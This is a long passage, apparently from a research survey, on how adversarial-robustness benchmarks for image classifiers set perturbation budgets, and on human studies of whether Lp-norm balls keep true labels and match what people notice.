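In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images whose values they had rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Their budget was therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the brightness range, so it cannot be compared directly with later budgets.

The budget of 8 comes from Mądry and colleagues, who again gave no reason for it. It is half the 2016 cap for ImageNet and one of the four values in the contest, which the organisers had announced a month before the paper appeared. These matches may be coincidences, since the paper doesn't mention the cap or the contest as a basis for its budget.

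*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives two limits for CIFAR-10 that can be used to judge the 8/255 budget after the fact. It estimates that people start to see the change above 16/255 and can no longer recognise the class above 30/255. The first limit suits an attacker who must go unnoticed, and the second suits a ball in which every point is given the original image's label. A budget of 8/255 is half the first limit and about a quarter of the second, but neither gives a reason to choose that value. Both limits are also rough, because they rest on the researchers' own impressions of example images. Finding the point at which people stop agreeing on a label takes experiments.

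The L2 budget of 0.5 is the hardest to account for. Croce and colleagues again do not say which paper introduced it, and it is not a conversion of the L-infinity budget. The L2 budget would have to be about 1.74 to cover the whole L-infinity ball, a figure that *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) also reports.

### The DEEPSEC dispute

By 2019, the usual budgets were familiar enough that Carlini treated a departure from them as a mistake. Xiang Ling and colleagues had published DEEPSEC at a leading security conference. This software platform reimplemented many attacks and defences and ran them against each other. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) argued that the platform's results were badly misleading and objected, among other things, to the size of the permitted changes.

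DEEPSEC tested CIFAR-10 models at L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. On the 0-255 pixel scale, these are 25.5 and 51, about three and six times the usual 8. Other experiments went up to 0.5 and 0.6. Carlini objected that an Lp budget is meant to ensure that the true label cannot change, and that budgets this large fail to do so.

At a budget of 0.6, an attacker can turn an image grey or replace it with a different one. A black pixel at 0 can rise as far as 0.6 and a white pixel at 1 can fall as far as 0.4, so every pixel can reach any value between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever its original brightness. That range can hold a faint copy of any other picture, with a fifth of the normal contrast. An attacker could replace a handwritten 3 with a pale but legible 7 and stay within the budget, and the model would be marked wrong for reading it as a 7.

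This rules out budgets of 0.5 and above. The case against 0.1 and 0.2 is weaker, because it relies on their being three and six times a conventional budget that had no stated basis. Budgets should be judged by whether people can still recognise the images. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* gives a rough limit by which 0.2 (51/255) is far too large, while 0.1 (25.5/255) allows visible perturbations but is still acceptable.

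Carlini also objected that DEEPSEC averaged results for L-infinity, L2 and L0 attacks into one figure for each defence. A reported robustness of 60% therefore meant that an attacker who picked a norm at random (L-infinity half the time, L2 45% of the time and L0 the rest), then an attack at random, would fail 60% of the time. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. The average also penalised defences for failing against attacks they were never claimed to resist. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues, for instance, is claimed to be robust on CIFAR-10 only to L-infinity changes of up to about 0.031, but DEEPSEC also tested it against L0 attacks.

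Even if papers had agreed on a budget, their results could still have been unreliable. DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for the one-step attack on MNIST at the standard budget of 0.3. Carlini ran his own version of the attack on the same model and got 66%, which he posted as an issue on the project's GitHub page.

The excessive budgets were useful only for showing that an evaluation had gone wrong. In one of DEEPSEC's tables, an MNIST attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with 0.2, a case of the hardness inversion that Gilmer and colleagues describe. A budget of 0.6 is meaningless as a threat model, but it is a good test of an attack because any competent attack should defeat any classifier at that size.

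### RobustBench and the single budget

Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench with these criticisms in mind. They fault DEEPSEC for using excessively large perturbations, averaging over attacks, and testing defences in threat models they were not trained for. The RobustBench leaderboard tests each model at one fixed budget in the threat model it was trained for, and does not average over norms or attacks.

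They also exclude classifiers that behave randomly, run an optimisation procedure every time they label an image, or have gradients that are zero almost everywhere. These defences often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust, and no standard attack worked well on all of them. Croce and colleagues accepted that these exclusions might bias the leaderboard and said they would relax the rules if reliable tests became available.

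The two CIFAR-10 budgets also apply to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of 10. More classes mean finer distinctions, so a budget that leaves labels intact on CIFAR-10 may not do so on CIFAR-100. Croce and colleagues did not discuss this when they set the budgets.

Robust accuracy at 8/255 has risen a long way since 2017.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
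|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Yair Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 survey | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The 2017 figure comes from the researchers' own 20-step attack, while the others come from the leaderboard, so the first increase is only approximate. Clean accuracy also rose, and the best model in 2026 is only about one percentage point below an undefended one. Some of the improvement comes from more training data. Croce and colleagues mark models that use extra images, including Carmon's, because the extra data gives a clear advantage on both measures.

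Out of 100 test images, the 2026 model mislabels about 6 without any attack and another 18 under attack. These results apply to a single distance, 8/255, and the leaderboard even flags models whose developers used 0.031 (7.9/255) instead.

### What a single budget hides

The alternative to a fixed budget is to measure accuracy at many budgets and plot a curve. The curve starts at clean accuracy, where the budget is zero, and never rises as the budget grows. A leaderboard with a fixed budget records one point on this curve.

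Two invented models show how much this can leave out.

| Budget (out of 255) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 75% | 60% | 20% | 2% |
| Model B | 85% | 72% | 58% | 44% | 30% |

At 8/255, model A's accuracy under attack is two points higher than model B's. If the attacker can change each pixel value by four more steps, model A misclassifies most of the images it had still classified correctly at 8/255, while model B's accuracy falls much less. A user who doesn't know exactly how strong the attacks will be would probably prefer model B, but a leaderboard at 8/255 would rank it lower.

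Adversarial training can produce curves like model A's, because it doesn't penalize a model for failing just outside the ball. When Mądry and colleagues tested their own networks at a range of budgets, accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply just past 0.3, the budget used in training.

The learned thresholds would help to explain this. The example filter above outputs zero for any pixel below 0.4, so an attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot change its output for a black pixel. With a budget of 0.45, the attacker can raise the pixel to 0.45, and the filter outputs 0.05. That change is small, but most of an MNIST image is black background, and the attacker can change all of it at once. A defence of this kind works well until the budget exceeds the threshold, and then it lets through changes across the whole picture.

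The pattern of a model's failures can also change with the budget. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) counted, for each of 500 images that an ImageNet model classified correctly, how many mutually perpendicular directions led to an error at budgets of 4, 10 and 16. At 10 and above, most images had either no such directions or more than 90. Two models with the same robust accuracy could differ in these counts.

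Other researchers have built evaluations around the whole curve. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) introduced a new testing platform partly because existing ones did not provide robustness curves. Producing a curve need not take much more computation than testing at a single budget. Some attacks, including one of the four in RobustBench's sequence, search for the smallest change that fools the model rather than working within a fixed budget. If the smallest change found for an image is 5/255, the model counts as right on that image at any smaller budget and wrong at any larger one. A single run over the test set therefore gives an entire curve, although, as with any attack, a better search could lower it.

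A ranking still needs one number per model. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* uses the area under the accuracy curve, which rewards a model for every budget at which it holds up. The area depends on where the curve ends, and this is why the paper had to set its limits of 16 and 30. For the two invented models, joining the points with straight lines gives these averages:

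| Range of budgets | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| 0 to 16 | 50.3% | 57.9% |

Model A performs better over the shorter range and model B over the longer one. Whoever draws the curve has to decide where to end it based on how large a change can be before it starts to alter what an image shows.

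## Whether images inside the ball keep their true label

Robust accuracy is computed as if every image in the ball had the same true label as the image at its centre. If an attacker can turn a 3 into a 5 without leaving the ball, the score is unreliable, because a model gets credit for still answering "3" and loses credit for correctly switching to "5".

### The smallest change that alters the label

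Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this premise into something they could test. They write O(x) for the label that people would give to an image x, with a special value ⊥ for images that people cannot label at all. The size of the smallest label-changing perturbation is then

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which O(x + δ) is neither O(x) nor ⊥.

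A change that only makes the image unreadable does not count, although no model could be expected to label such an image correctly either.

The familiar kind of adversarial example exploits a model's excessive sensitivity by changing its prediction while the true label stays the same. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes and the prediction does not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, illustrate this with a classifier that returns the same label for every input. This classifier is useless, yet it is perfectly stable in a ball of any size because no attack can change its prediction.

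Under an Lp norm, a change that alters an image's true label can be as small as a harmless one, which makes it hard to choose a radius. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change with an L2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible. If the radius is below 19, a model can be robust within it and still fail on imperceptible noise, but if the radius is 19 or more, the model has to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. The same conflict arises in any dataset with small objects, because an attacker can cover a small object with a small L2 change.

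A budget below ε*(x) keeps the true label unchanged, but the model may remain too sensitive to larger harmless changes. ε*(x) also differs from image to image, while benchmarks use one budget for all of them. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than other pairs, and warned that a single radius for a whole dataset may be hard to justify.

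### Why a better distance is hard to build

Replacing the Lp norm with a distance that fits human labels would be as hard as building a perfect classifier, according to Lemma 4 of Tramèr and colleagues. The lemma covers distances they call aligned, under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class.

Anyone with an aligned distance for digits can use it to build a perfect classifier. They store one labelled image of each digit and give each new image the label of the nearest stored one. A new image of a 7 must be closer to the stored 7 than to the other nine stored images, so the label is always right. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can define the distance between two images as 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they don't, and this distance is aligned.

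The lemma therefore rules out finding the right distance first and then using it to solve classification. It does not show that a better threat model is hard to build, or that L-infinity is the best available choice. Alignment is a very strict condition, since every photograph of a dog has to be closer to every other photograph of a dog than to any photograph of a cat. A useful set of permitted changes only has to leave out those that alter the label, and it can leave out many harmless ones too.

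### Redrawing digits within the budget

Jacobsen and colleagues showed that rounding every pixel to 0 or 1, which makes the MNIST classifier robust, can also make it miss a change in the digit. An attacker adds the missing strokes of a 4 to a handwritten 1, in grey at a brightness of 0.49. People see a 4, but rounding sets the grey strokes back to 0, so the network receives the original 1 and classifies the image as a 1.

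That example needs a budget of almost 0.5. To test smaller budgets, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that searches for label-changing images near a given digit. It takes training images of other digits, rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, shears and resizes them, and picks the closest match. For L-infinity, it then moves every pixel of the original towards the match as far as the budget allows. For L0, it groups the differing pixels into clusters and tries every combination of them. A generative model scores how plausible each result is as a digit, which let the program halve the number of altered pixels on average.

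The program doesn't use the classifier under attack, so the same images can test any model. One member of the team also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that kept the changes within the perturbation limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label other than the original. All the raters agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unmodified images.

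| Attack on MNIST | Share of images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The standard MNIST budget of 0.3 is therefore large enough to change the true label of a sizeable minority of digits. These figures are lower bounds, because a failed attempt shows only that one particular alteration did not change the label. The gap between automated and hand-made images at 0.4 suggests that the program missed many alterations that would have changed the label.

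Part of the jump between 0.3 and 0.4 may come from contrast. At 0.3, an attacker can dim a white stroke only to 0.7 and brighten a new stroke on the black background only to 0.3. At 0.4, these values become 0.6 and 0.4, so the original stroke stands out much less against the new one.

The exact figure for 0.3 is uncertain, but even 14%, the lower of the two reported, is enough to contradict the premise that images inside the ball keep their true label. An earlier version of the study, by Jacobsen and colleagues (the same five people), gives 21% in a table, but its text gives 14 images out of 100 under the 70% rule. For L0, the table gives 55% and the text 48. The higher figures probably count all images whose most common label changed, whether or not 70% of the raters agreed.

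### A valid proof about the wrong labels

Certified robustness has the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST model that another group had certified at a radius of 0.4. For 87% of the test images, a proof guarantees that the model gives every image in the ball the original image's correct label.

On the 100 automated images at 0.4, the model returned the original digit's label 96% of the time. It agreed with the human raters 63% of the time according to the paper's main results, or 60% according to the introduction. On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with the raters 12% of the time.

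People changed their label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a model that never changed its answer would agree with them on the remaining 63% and 12%. The certified model almost never changed its answer, which explains these figures. The proof is valid and guarantees a constant prediction, but a constant prediction is wrong wherever the digit has become a different one.

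### Whether robust training makes this worse

An undefended model might also miss these changes, so Tramèr and colleagues compared several models on the images whose labels had changed. The first column of results shows ordinary robust accuracy at 0.3, scored against the original labels. The other three columns show how often each model agreed with the new human label.

| MNIST model | Robust accuracy, L-infinity 0.3 | Agreement, L0 | Agreement, L-infinity 0.3 | Agreement, L-infinity 0.4 |
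|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity 0.3 | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 8% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Sparse L0 defence | 8% | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Adversarial training, L2 budget of 2 | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |

ABS and Binary-ABS are two versions of a defence called analysis by synthesis. Some entries test a model under a norm or budget that its developers' robustness claims did not cover, so these entries do not refute those claims.

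Every defended model matched human labels less often than the undefended model, and the two models with the highest robust accuracy at 0.3 never matched them at that budget. But the results at 0.3 are based on about 21 images, so the undefended model's 33% is only seven correct answers. In the 2019 version of the study, the undefended baseline got none of the L-infinity images right and 54% of the L0 images, slightly below ABS. The comparison at 0.3 evidently depends on which undefended network the researchers choose.

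Better evidence comes from networks that share an architecture and differ only in their training budget. As Tramèr and colleagues raised the L-infinity budget from 0 towards 0.4, the networks agreed with people less and less. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on label-changing images at 0.3 and above, so the harm extended past the training budget. Ordinary robustness doesn't extend in this way, and a network trained at 0.3 had a robust accuracy of only 7% at 0.4.

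### How an overly robust model passes its tests

On MNIST, a model can miss the difference between a 3 and an altered 3 that people read as a 5, yet still classify ordinary test images correctly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the tidiness of the dataset, whose digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Images like the altered digits hardly occur in it, so neither training nor testing penalises a model for getting them wrong.

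Such a dataset can also contain features that predict the label and survive large changes but have little to do with what defines a digit. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST image shows an 8, even after changes of up to 0.4, but people would not identify an 8 by counting bright pixels.

The paper includes a small mathematical model of this situation. In simplified form, each input has two features:

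- a is either −1/2 or +1/2, and its sign is the true label.
- b is either −1 or +1. In the world at large it is almost unrelated to the label, but in the cleaned-up dataset it nearly always has the same sign as a.

Suppose a classifier uses only the sign of b. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.99 cannot flip that sign, so the classifier's measured robust accuracy is nearly perfect. But the same attacker can flip the sign of a with a change of only slightly more than 0.5, which changes the true label without changing the classifier's answer. The attacker can therefore make the classifier's answer differ from the true label on every input it would otherwise get right.

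If a researcher knows that a feature is irrelevant, varying it at random during training will stop the model from relying on it. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST by rotating and shifting digits during adversarial training. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

### What people see in altered photographs

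Photographs may not be as easy to redraw as MNIST digits. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports online studies of both kinds of image, with 399 participants in total. Each participant chose labels for 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw adversarial images designed to fool only a neural network, and a third saw images designed to mislead people as well. The networks were the robust ones that Mądry and colleagues had published.

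| Dataset and size of change | Unaltered images | Designed to fool only the network | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0, about 4.5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the participants' average accuracy against the original labels. In each row, the two kinds of altered image are the same or nearly the same distance from their originals, but people's accuracy on them differs by 32 to 94 percentage points, so distance alone did not determine what people saw.

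For the L0 study, a team member edited 75 digits by hand, changing an average of about 35 of the 784 pixels in each. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used similar automated attacks to make both kinds of altered image. They steered one attack towards high structural similarity to the original (a standard measure of how alike two images look) and the other towards low structural similarity.

Accuracy can fall because an image has become unclear, even if it has not acquired a new label. People who saw the hand-edited digits rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5 on average, so most of those digits had probably become convincing examples of other digits. Average confidence was only about 3 on the CIFAR-10 images designed to mislead people, so many of those images had probably become unclear rather than clear pictures of something else.

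The CIFAR-10 results are also weak evidence about current benchmarks, because the changes were much larger than those benchmarks allow. An L2 length of 6 is 12 times the RobustBench budget of 0.5, and an L∞ size of 0.1 is about three times the budget of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that smaller changes might not mislead people at all. They added that smaller budgets might also prevent ordinary attacks from working, but attacks at 8/255 still defeat undefended CIFAR-10 models.

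Tramèr and colleagues point to CIFAR-10 defences designed for a budget of 32/255, well above 8/255. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can blend one class into another at that size. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that models with these defences may already be too invariant.

### Testing 8/255 directly

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a model with a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the standard CIFAR-10 budget, so 2,629 of the 10,000 test images counted as failures. Three members of the research group labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 and then the originals. OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions as a fourth rater.

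The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, 28% of those examined and about 7% of the test set. They called 39% of the invalid images, or roughly 280, deceptive, because most of the raters had made the same mistake as the model. In these images, the attack had added visible features of another animal or object. The raters found the other invalid images ambiguous.

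At face value, 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images. The earlier estimate that people can recognise the class up to 30/255 came from looking at examples and cannot be right for every image.

The size of the problem is much less certain, because the panel had only three colleagues and the 2,629 images are a difficult sample. The model's accuracy without any attack was 93.68%, so it would have mislabelled 632 test images anyway. The raters' average accuracy on the attacked images works out at about 64%, roughly 25% lower than on the originals, so they must have misjudged more than a tenth of the originals. Some of the 727 images may therefore have been unclear before the attack.

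There are also reasons to think 727 is too low. The attack searched for images that the model would get wrong, so any change in the true label was a side effect. A search designed to change what people see, like the one on MNIST, might succeed more often. Also, nobody checked the other 7,371 images, on which the attack had failed. The balls around them could contain pictures that people would label differently but the model would not, and this procedure could not have found them.

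Bartoldson and colleagues found the reverse of the scoring error on MNIST, where the certified model was credited for keeping a label that no longer applied. On the deceptive CIFAR-10 images, the model's prediction changed to the same new label that most of the raters chose, but was scored as an error. Leaving out all the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Human accuracy on the full benchmark would be about 90%, assuming that people label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately projected that robust accuracy would also level off near 90% with more computation and better training data. The agreement may be partly luck, but both figures suggest that a model that labelled images as people do would not reach 100% on this benchmark.

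Invalid images can also appear during training. In one case, a ten-step training attack made a horse look like a dog, or like something between the two. Adversarial training then teaches the model to label that image a horse.

### Why gaps between dataset images do not settle the question

Other evidence seems to support the standard budgets. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives each dataset's smallest distance and the budget they considered typical.

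| Dataset | Typical budget | Closest pair with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

A few duplicates and very noisy images were first excluded from SVHN, and similarly from Restricted ImageNet. In every dataset, the closest two images of different classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, so the balls around images of different classes never overlap.

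They then proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust at radius r. This classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can move an image at most 0.031 away from its own class. The image started at least 0.212 from every other class, so it is still at least 0.181 from them, and the prediction cannot change.

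Yang and colleagues used this result to argue that robustness does not have to reduce accuracy on such data. They noted that they measured finite datasets, while the theorem assumes the full range of possible images in each class is known.

The theorem assumes that the label of the centre image is correct throughout the ball, so it doesn't show that the labels there are true. The distance to the class "dog" is also measured to the nearest dog photograph in the dataset, but it should be measured to the nearest image that people would call a dog. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values. A single ball can therefore contain up to 17^3,072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits, while the whole dataset contains 60,000 images. An image in the ball may look like a dog even if no dog photograph in the dataset is near it.

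This happens on MNIST. Its closest pair is 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 do not overlap and the theorem applies. Yet when some images were perturbed with a budget of exactly 0.3, people gave them different labels. If someone gradually turns a 3 into the nearest 8, people will stop seeing a 3 somewhere along the way, and the distance between the two digits doesn't show where.

Two later papers found other weaknesses in separation as a guide. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far enough from other classes to pass the test and still be closer to one of them than to the rest of its own class. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would then get it wrong. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training with less than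 a fifth of the budget that class separation would suggest, and concluded that separation is of limited use for choosing a budget in practice.

The theorem is also compatible with the human study at 8/255. If the gaps measured in the dataset hold, a classifier like the one Yang and colleagues describe could reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on the roughly 280 deceptive images it would have to give an answer that most of the human raters had rejected.

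## Whether pixel distance matches what people notice

People can notice changes to an image that are far too small to make them label it differently. Someone may see faint speckle on a photograph of a cat and still call it a cat. The labelling experiments therefore don't settle whether an Lp ball is suitable for researchers' other use of it, to contain the changes that nobody would notice.

A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer detects. It varies from person to person, so experimenters often report a median. If some Lp norm measured what people notice, every just noticeable change to an image would have the same length in that norm, whichever pixels it altered. A ball of that radius would contain exactly the changes that go unnoticed.

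### Why equal distances look unequal

Engineers who compress and restore pictures had compared pixel distance with human vision well before 2013. They usually measured distance by the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values in the image, so two altered versions of a picture with the same mean squared error are at the same L2 distance from the original.

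Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a photograph of Albert Einstein in six ways that produced nearly the same mean squared error, between 306 and 313. They shifted its brightness, stretched its contrast, added two kinds of noise, compressed it heavily and blurred it. The brightness-shifted and contrast-stretched versions keep their detail, while the compressed and blurred ones are plainly damaged. Yet the brightness shift moved every pixel by about 18 grey levels out of 255, more than twice what the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows.

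Another of their examples counts against every Lp norm at once. They added 20 grey levels to every pixel of a picture, then made a second version in which each pixel went up or down by 20 at random. The first version is slightly lighter than the original, and the second is grainy all over. But an Lp norm depends only on the sizes of the changes, and every pixel changed by 20 in both versions, so they are equally far from the original in every Lp norm from L0 to L-infinity.

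Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, notes that people cannot tell the exact intensity of a pixel because the visual system relies on relative differences and contrast. Adding the same amount to every pixel preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels, while randomly adding or subtracting that amount creates new differences across the image. Sensitivity also depends on how fine a pattern is, and busy surroundings can hide a change, which is called masking. When Wang and Bovik spread noise evenly over a photograph, it looked severe on the smooth areas of a face and negligible on patterned areas.

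An Lp norm cannot account for smooth areas or textures, because it ignores how the pixels are arranged. Shuffling the pixels of the original and the altered image in the same way would destroy these features but leave the distance between the two images unchanged.

Engineers knew about these faults but kept using the mean squared error. Wang and Bovik say this was partly because it is simple to compute and easy to optimise, and partly because "everyone else uses it". Many of the papers that Sen and colleagues surveyed ten years later used pixel norms because others did.

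### Similar images that lie far apart

Pixel distance can also be very large between images that look alike. For example, a picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, looks the same to a viewer after it moves sideways by one pixel. But a row of 0, 1, 0, 1 has become 1, 0, 1, 0. Every value has changed by the maximum, so the L-infinity distance is 1. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the L2 distance is √3,072, or about 55.4, the largest possible between two such images.

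Photographs are smoother than this, but the effect is still strong. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images, a dog and a horse, that another group had slightly rotated and shifted. Each altered image differed from its original in at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values. The distances were at least 15.83 in L2 and 0.87 in L-infinity, about 32 and 28 times the RobustBench budgets of 0.5 and 8/255. Small shifts and rotations of the Einstein photograph also produced a mean squared error of 577 to 873, up to nearly three times that of the blurred version, with a negligible loss of quality.

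Enlarging the ball would not help. An L-infinity radius of 0.87 would include the rotated dog, but robustness is impossible at any radius above 0.5, because the ball around every image then contains the same uniform grey image.

These examples concern how similar two images look, not whether people can detect the change. A viewer switching between the two pictures of the dog would probably see the image move, but someone who saw only the rotated picture, which is more common outside a laboratory, would have little reason to suspect anything.

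### Measuring the threshold directly

Sen and colleagues tested whether any Lp norm could describe just noticeable differences. They let the threshold vary from image to image, which made their test more lenient than a benchmark that uses one threshold for every image.

They used three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, at 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values each. For each photograph they prepared ten directions of change. In eight, they changed every value in a chosen set by the same amount, raising dark values and lowering bright ones. The sets contained one value, 288 values, 30,603 values or all 268,203. The sets also differed in position (a central box, scattered dots or the area around the eyes) and in colour (red only, or red, green and blue together). The other two directions came from the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent.

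Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time and stopped when the picture first looked different. They could step back to see the original again. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and excluded 26 who failed at least one of four attention checks, leaving 42. In each check, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20, and the participant had to stop within two steps of it.

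If s values each change by a, the length of the change is a × s^(1/p). The table applies this formula to the median thresholds for four changes to the cat.

| Change to the cat image | Values changed | Median threshold (also the L-infinity length) | L2 length | L3 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small central box, all colours | 288 | 35 | 594 | 231 |
| Large central box, all colours | 30,603 | 12 | 2,099 | 375 |
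| Scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 62 | 1,052 | 409 |
| Around the eyes, red only | 288 | 37 | 628 | 244 |

Participants noticed the large box at 12 steps and the small one only at 35, but the two thresholds would be the same if people judged by L-infinity. L2 errs in the opposite direction, since it measures the just noticeable change to the large box as three and a half times as long as the one to the small box. The two changes would be equal at a p of about 4.4, so the boxes alone cannot rule out every norm.

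The change to scattered pixels can be compared with the change around the eyes because both affect 288 values, so the factor s^(1/p) cancels. The scattered change is 62/37, or about 1.7, times as long as the change around the eyes for every p > 0. Participants presumably paid more attention to the eyes, and no choice of p can represent that. L0 fails because it equals 288 for both changes however strong they are, while participants noticed the changes only above a certain strength.

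The panda image provided two more counterexamples. Participants noticed scattered changes to all three colour values of 96 pixels at a median of 31 steps, but changes to just the red value of 288 pixels at a median of 57.5, although 288 values changed in both cases. They also noticed a change to the large box at 6 steps, but a change to the whole image at 9.5. At the same strength, the whole-image change is at least as large as the box change in every norm, so it should have been at least as easy to see if the norms matched what people notice. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the box stood out against the black and white fur.

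The panda results also allow a rough check on the standard budgets. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every value by the same amount, and its median threshold had an L1 length of 1,068,581, or about 4 steps for each of the 268,203 values. The typical participant therefore noticed the attack at about 4/255, which is the RobustBench budget for ImageNet. This is one image, and the participants were watching for a change with the original at hand. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the 2016 description, which said that people would see changes up to 16/255 as slight noise, if they noticed them at all.

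Sen and colleagues then put the measures on a common scale and ranked them by how much the distance between a picture and its just noticeable versions varied. With a perfect measure, all these versions would be at the same distance from the picture. The 3-norm varied least. In the table, it reduces the gap between the two boxes to a factor of about 1.6, but does not change the gap between the scattered pixels and the eyes. The 3-norm also did better than structural similarity and earth mover's distance, two alternatives to pixel norms. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one image's distribution of values into the other's.

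A distance between the last-layer outputs of a neural network did so badly that Sen and colleagues left it off their main chart. By this measure, the median just noticeable change to the macaw image was 1.8 for scattered red pixels and 13.6 for projected gradient descent. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the measure, because they computed it with Inception V3, the same network the attacks were designed to fool.

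The study does not claim to have found the correct measure, and even the 3-norm left considerable variation. It also notes that an inspector in a real application may never see the original image. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the study used three photographs and participants viewed them on their own screens. But a few clear exceptions are enough to refute the hypothesis that one norm works for every image and every change.

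### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two images one small patch at a time. It scores each pair of corresponding patches for similarity in brightness, contrast and structure, multiplies the three scores, and averages the products over the image. The structure score is essentially the correlation between the patches, so it is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places.

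Suppose every pixel in a patch with an average brightness of 100 rises by 18. Contrast and structure do not change, so both scores are 1. Leaving out some small constants, the brightness score is

2 × 100 × 118 / (100² + 118²) = 0.986.

The index therefore indicates a minor change, although the pixel distance is large. Wang and Bovik report nearly the same value for their Einstein photograph with shifted brightness. The table also includes a later version, complex wavelet SSIM, which they designed to tolerate small movements. Identical images score 1 on both indices.

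| Change to the Einstein photograph | SSIM | Complex wavelet SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Contrast stretch | 0.928 | 0.938 |
| Random noise | 0.576 | 0.814 |
| Heavy compression | 0.580 | 0.633 |
| Blur | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| Shift to the right | 0.404 | 0.933 |
| Clockwise rotation | 0.551 | 0.916 |

For the first five changes, which have almost the same L2 distance, SSIM matches the visible damage much better than pixel distance does. SSIM fails on the last two, where it gives a harmless shift a lower score than blur or heavy compression. The wavelet version of SSIM corrects this.

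SSIM can also be high for pictures of different things. Sharif and colleagues found a value of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals and 0.95 between two portraits with different faces. The first picture in each pair scored lower against a noisy copy of itself, at 0.77 for the animal and 0.87 for the portrait. An SSIM limit loose enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow a different animal or person. The rotated horse from CIFAR-10 scored only 0.36 against its original.

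Part of the trouble is that SSIM measures image quality, while an attacker who must avoid detection needs a measure of visibility. A change in brightness may be easy to see without harming the picture, so it can reasonably get a good quality score. Sen and colleagues found that just noticeable changes to the panda did not share one SSIM value either.

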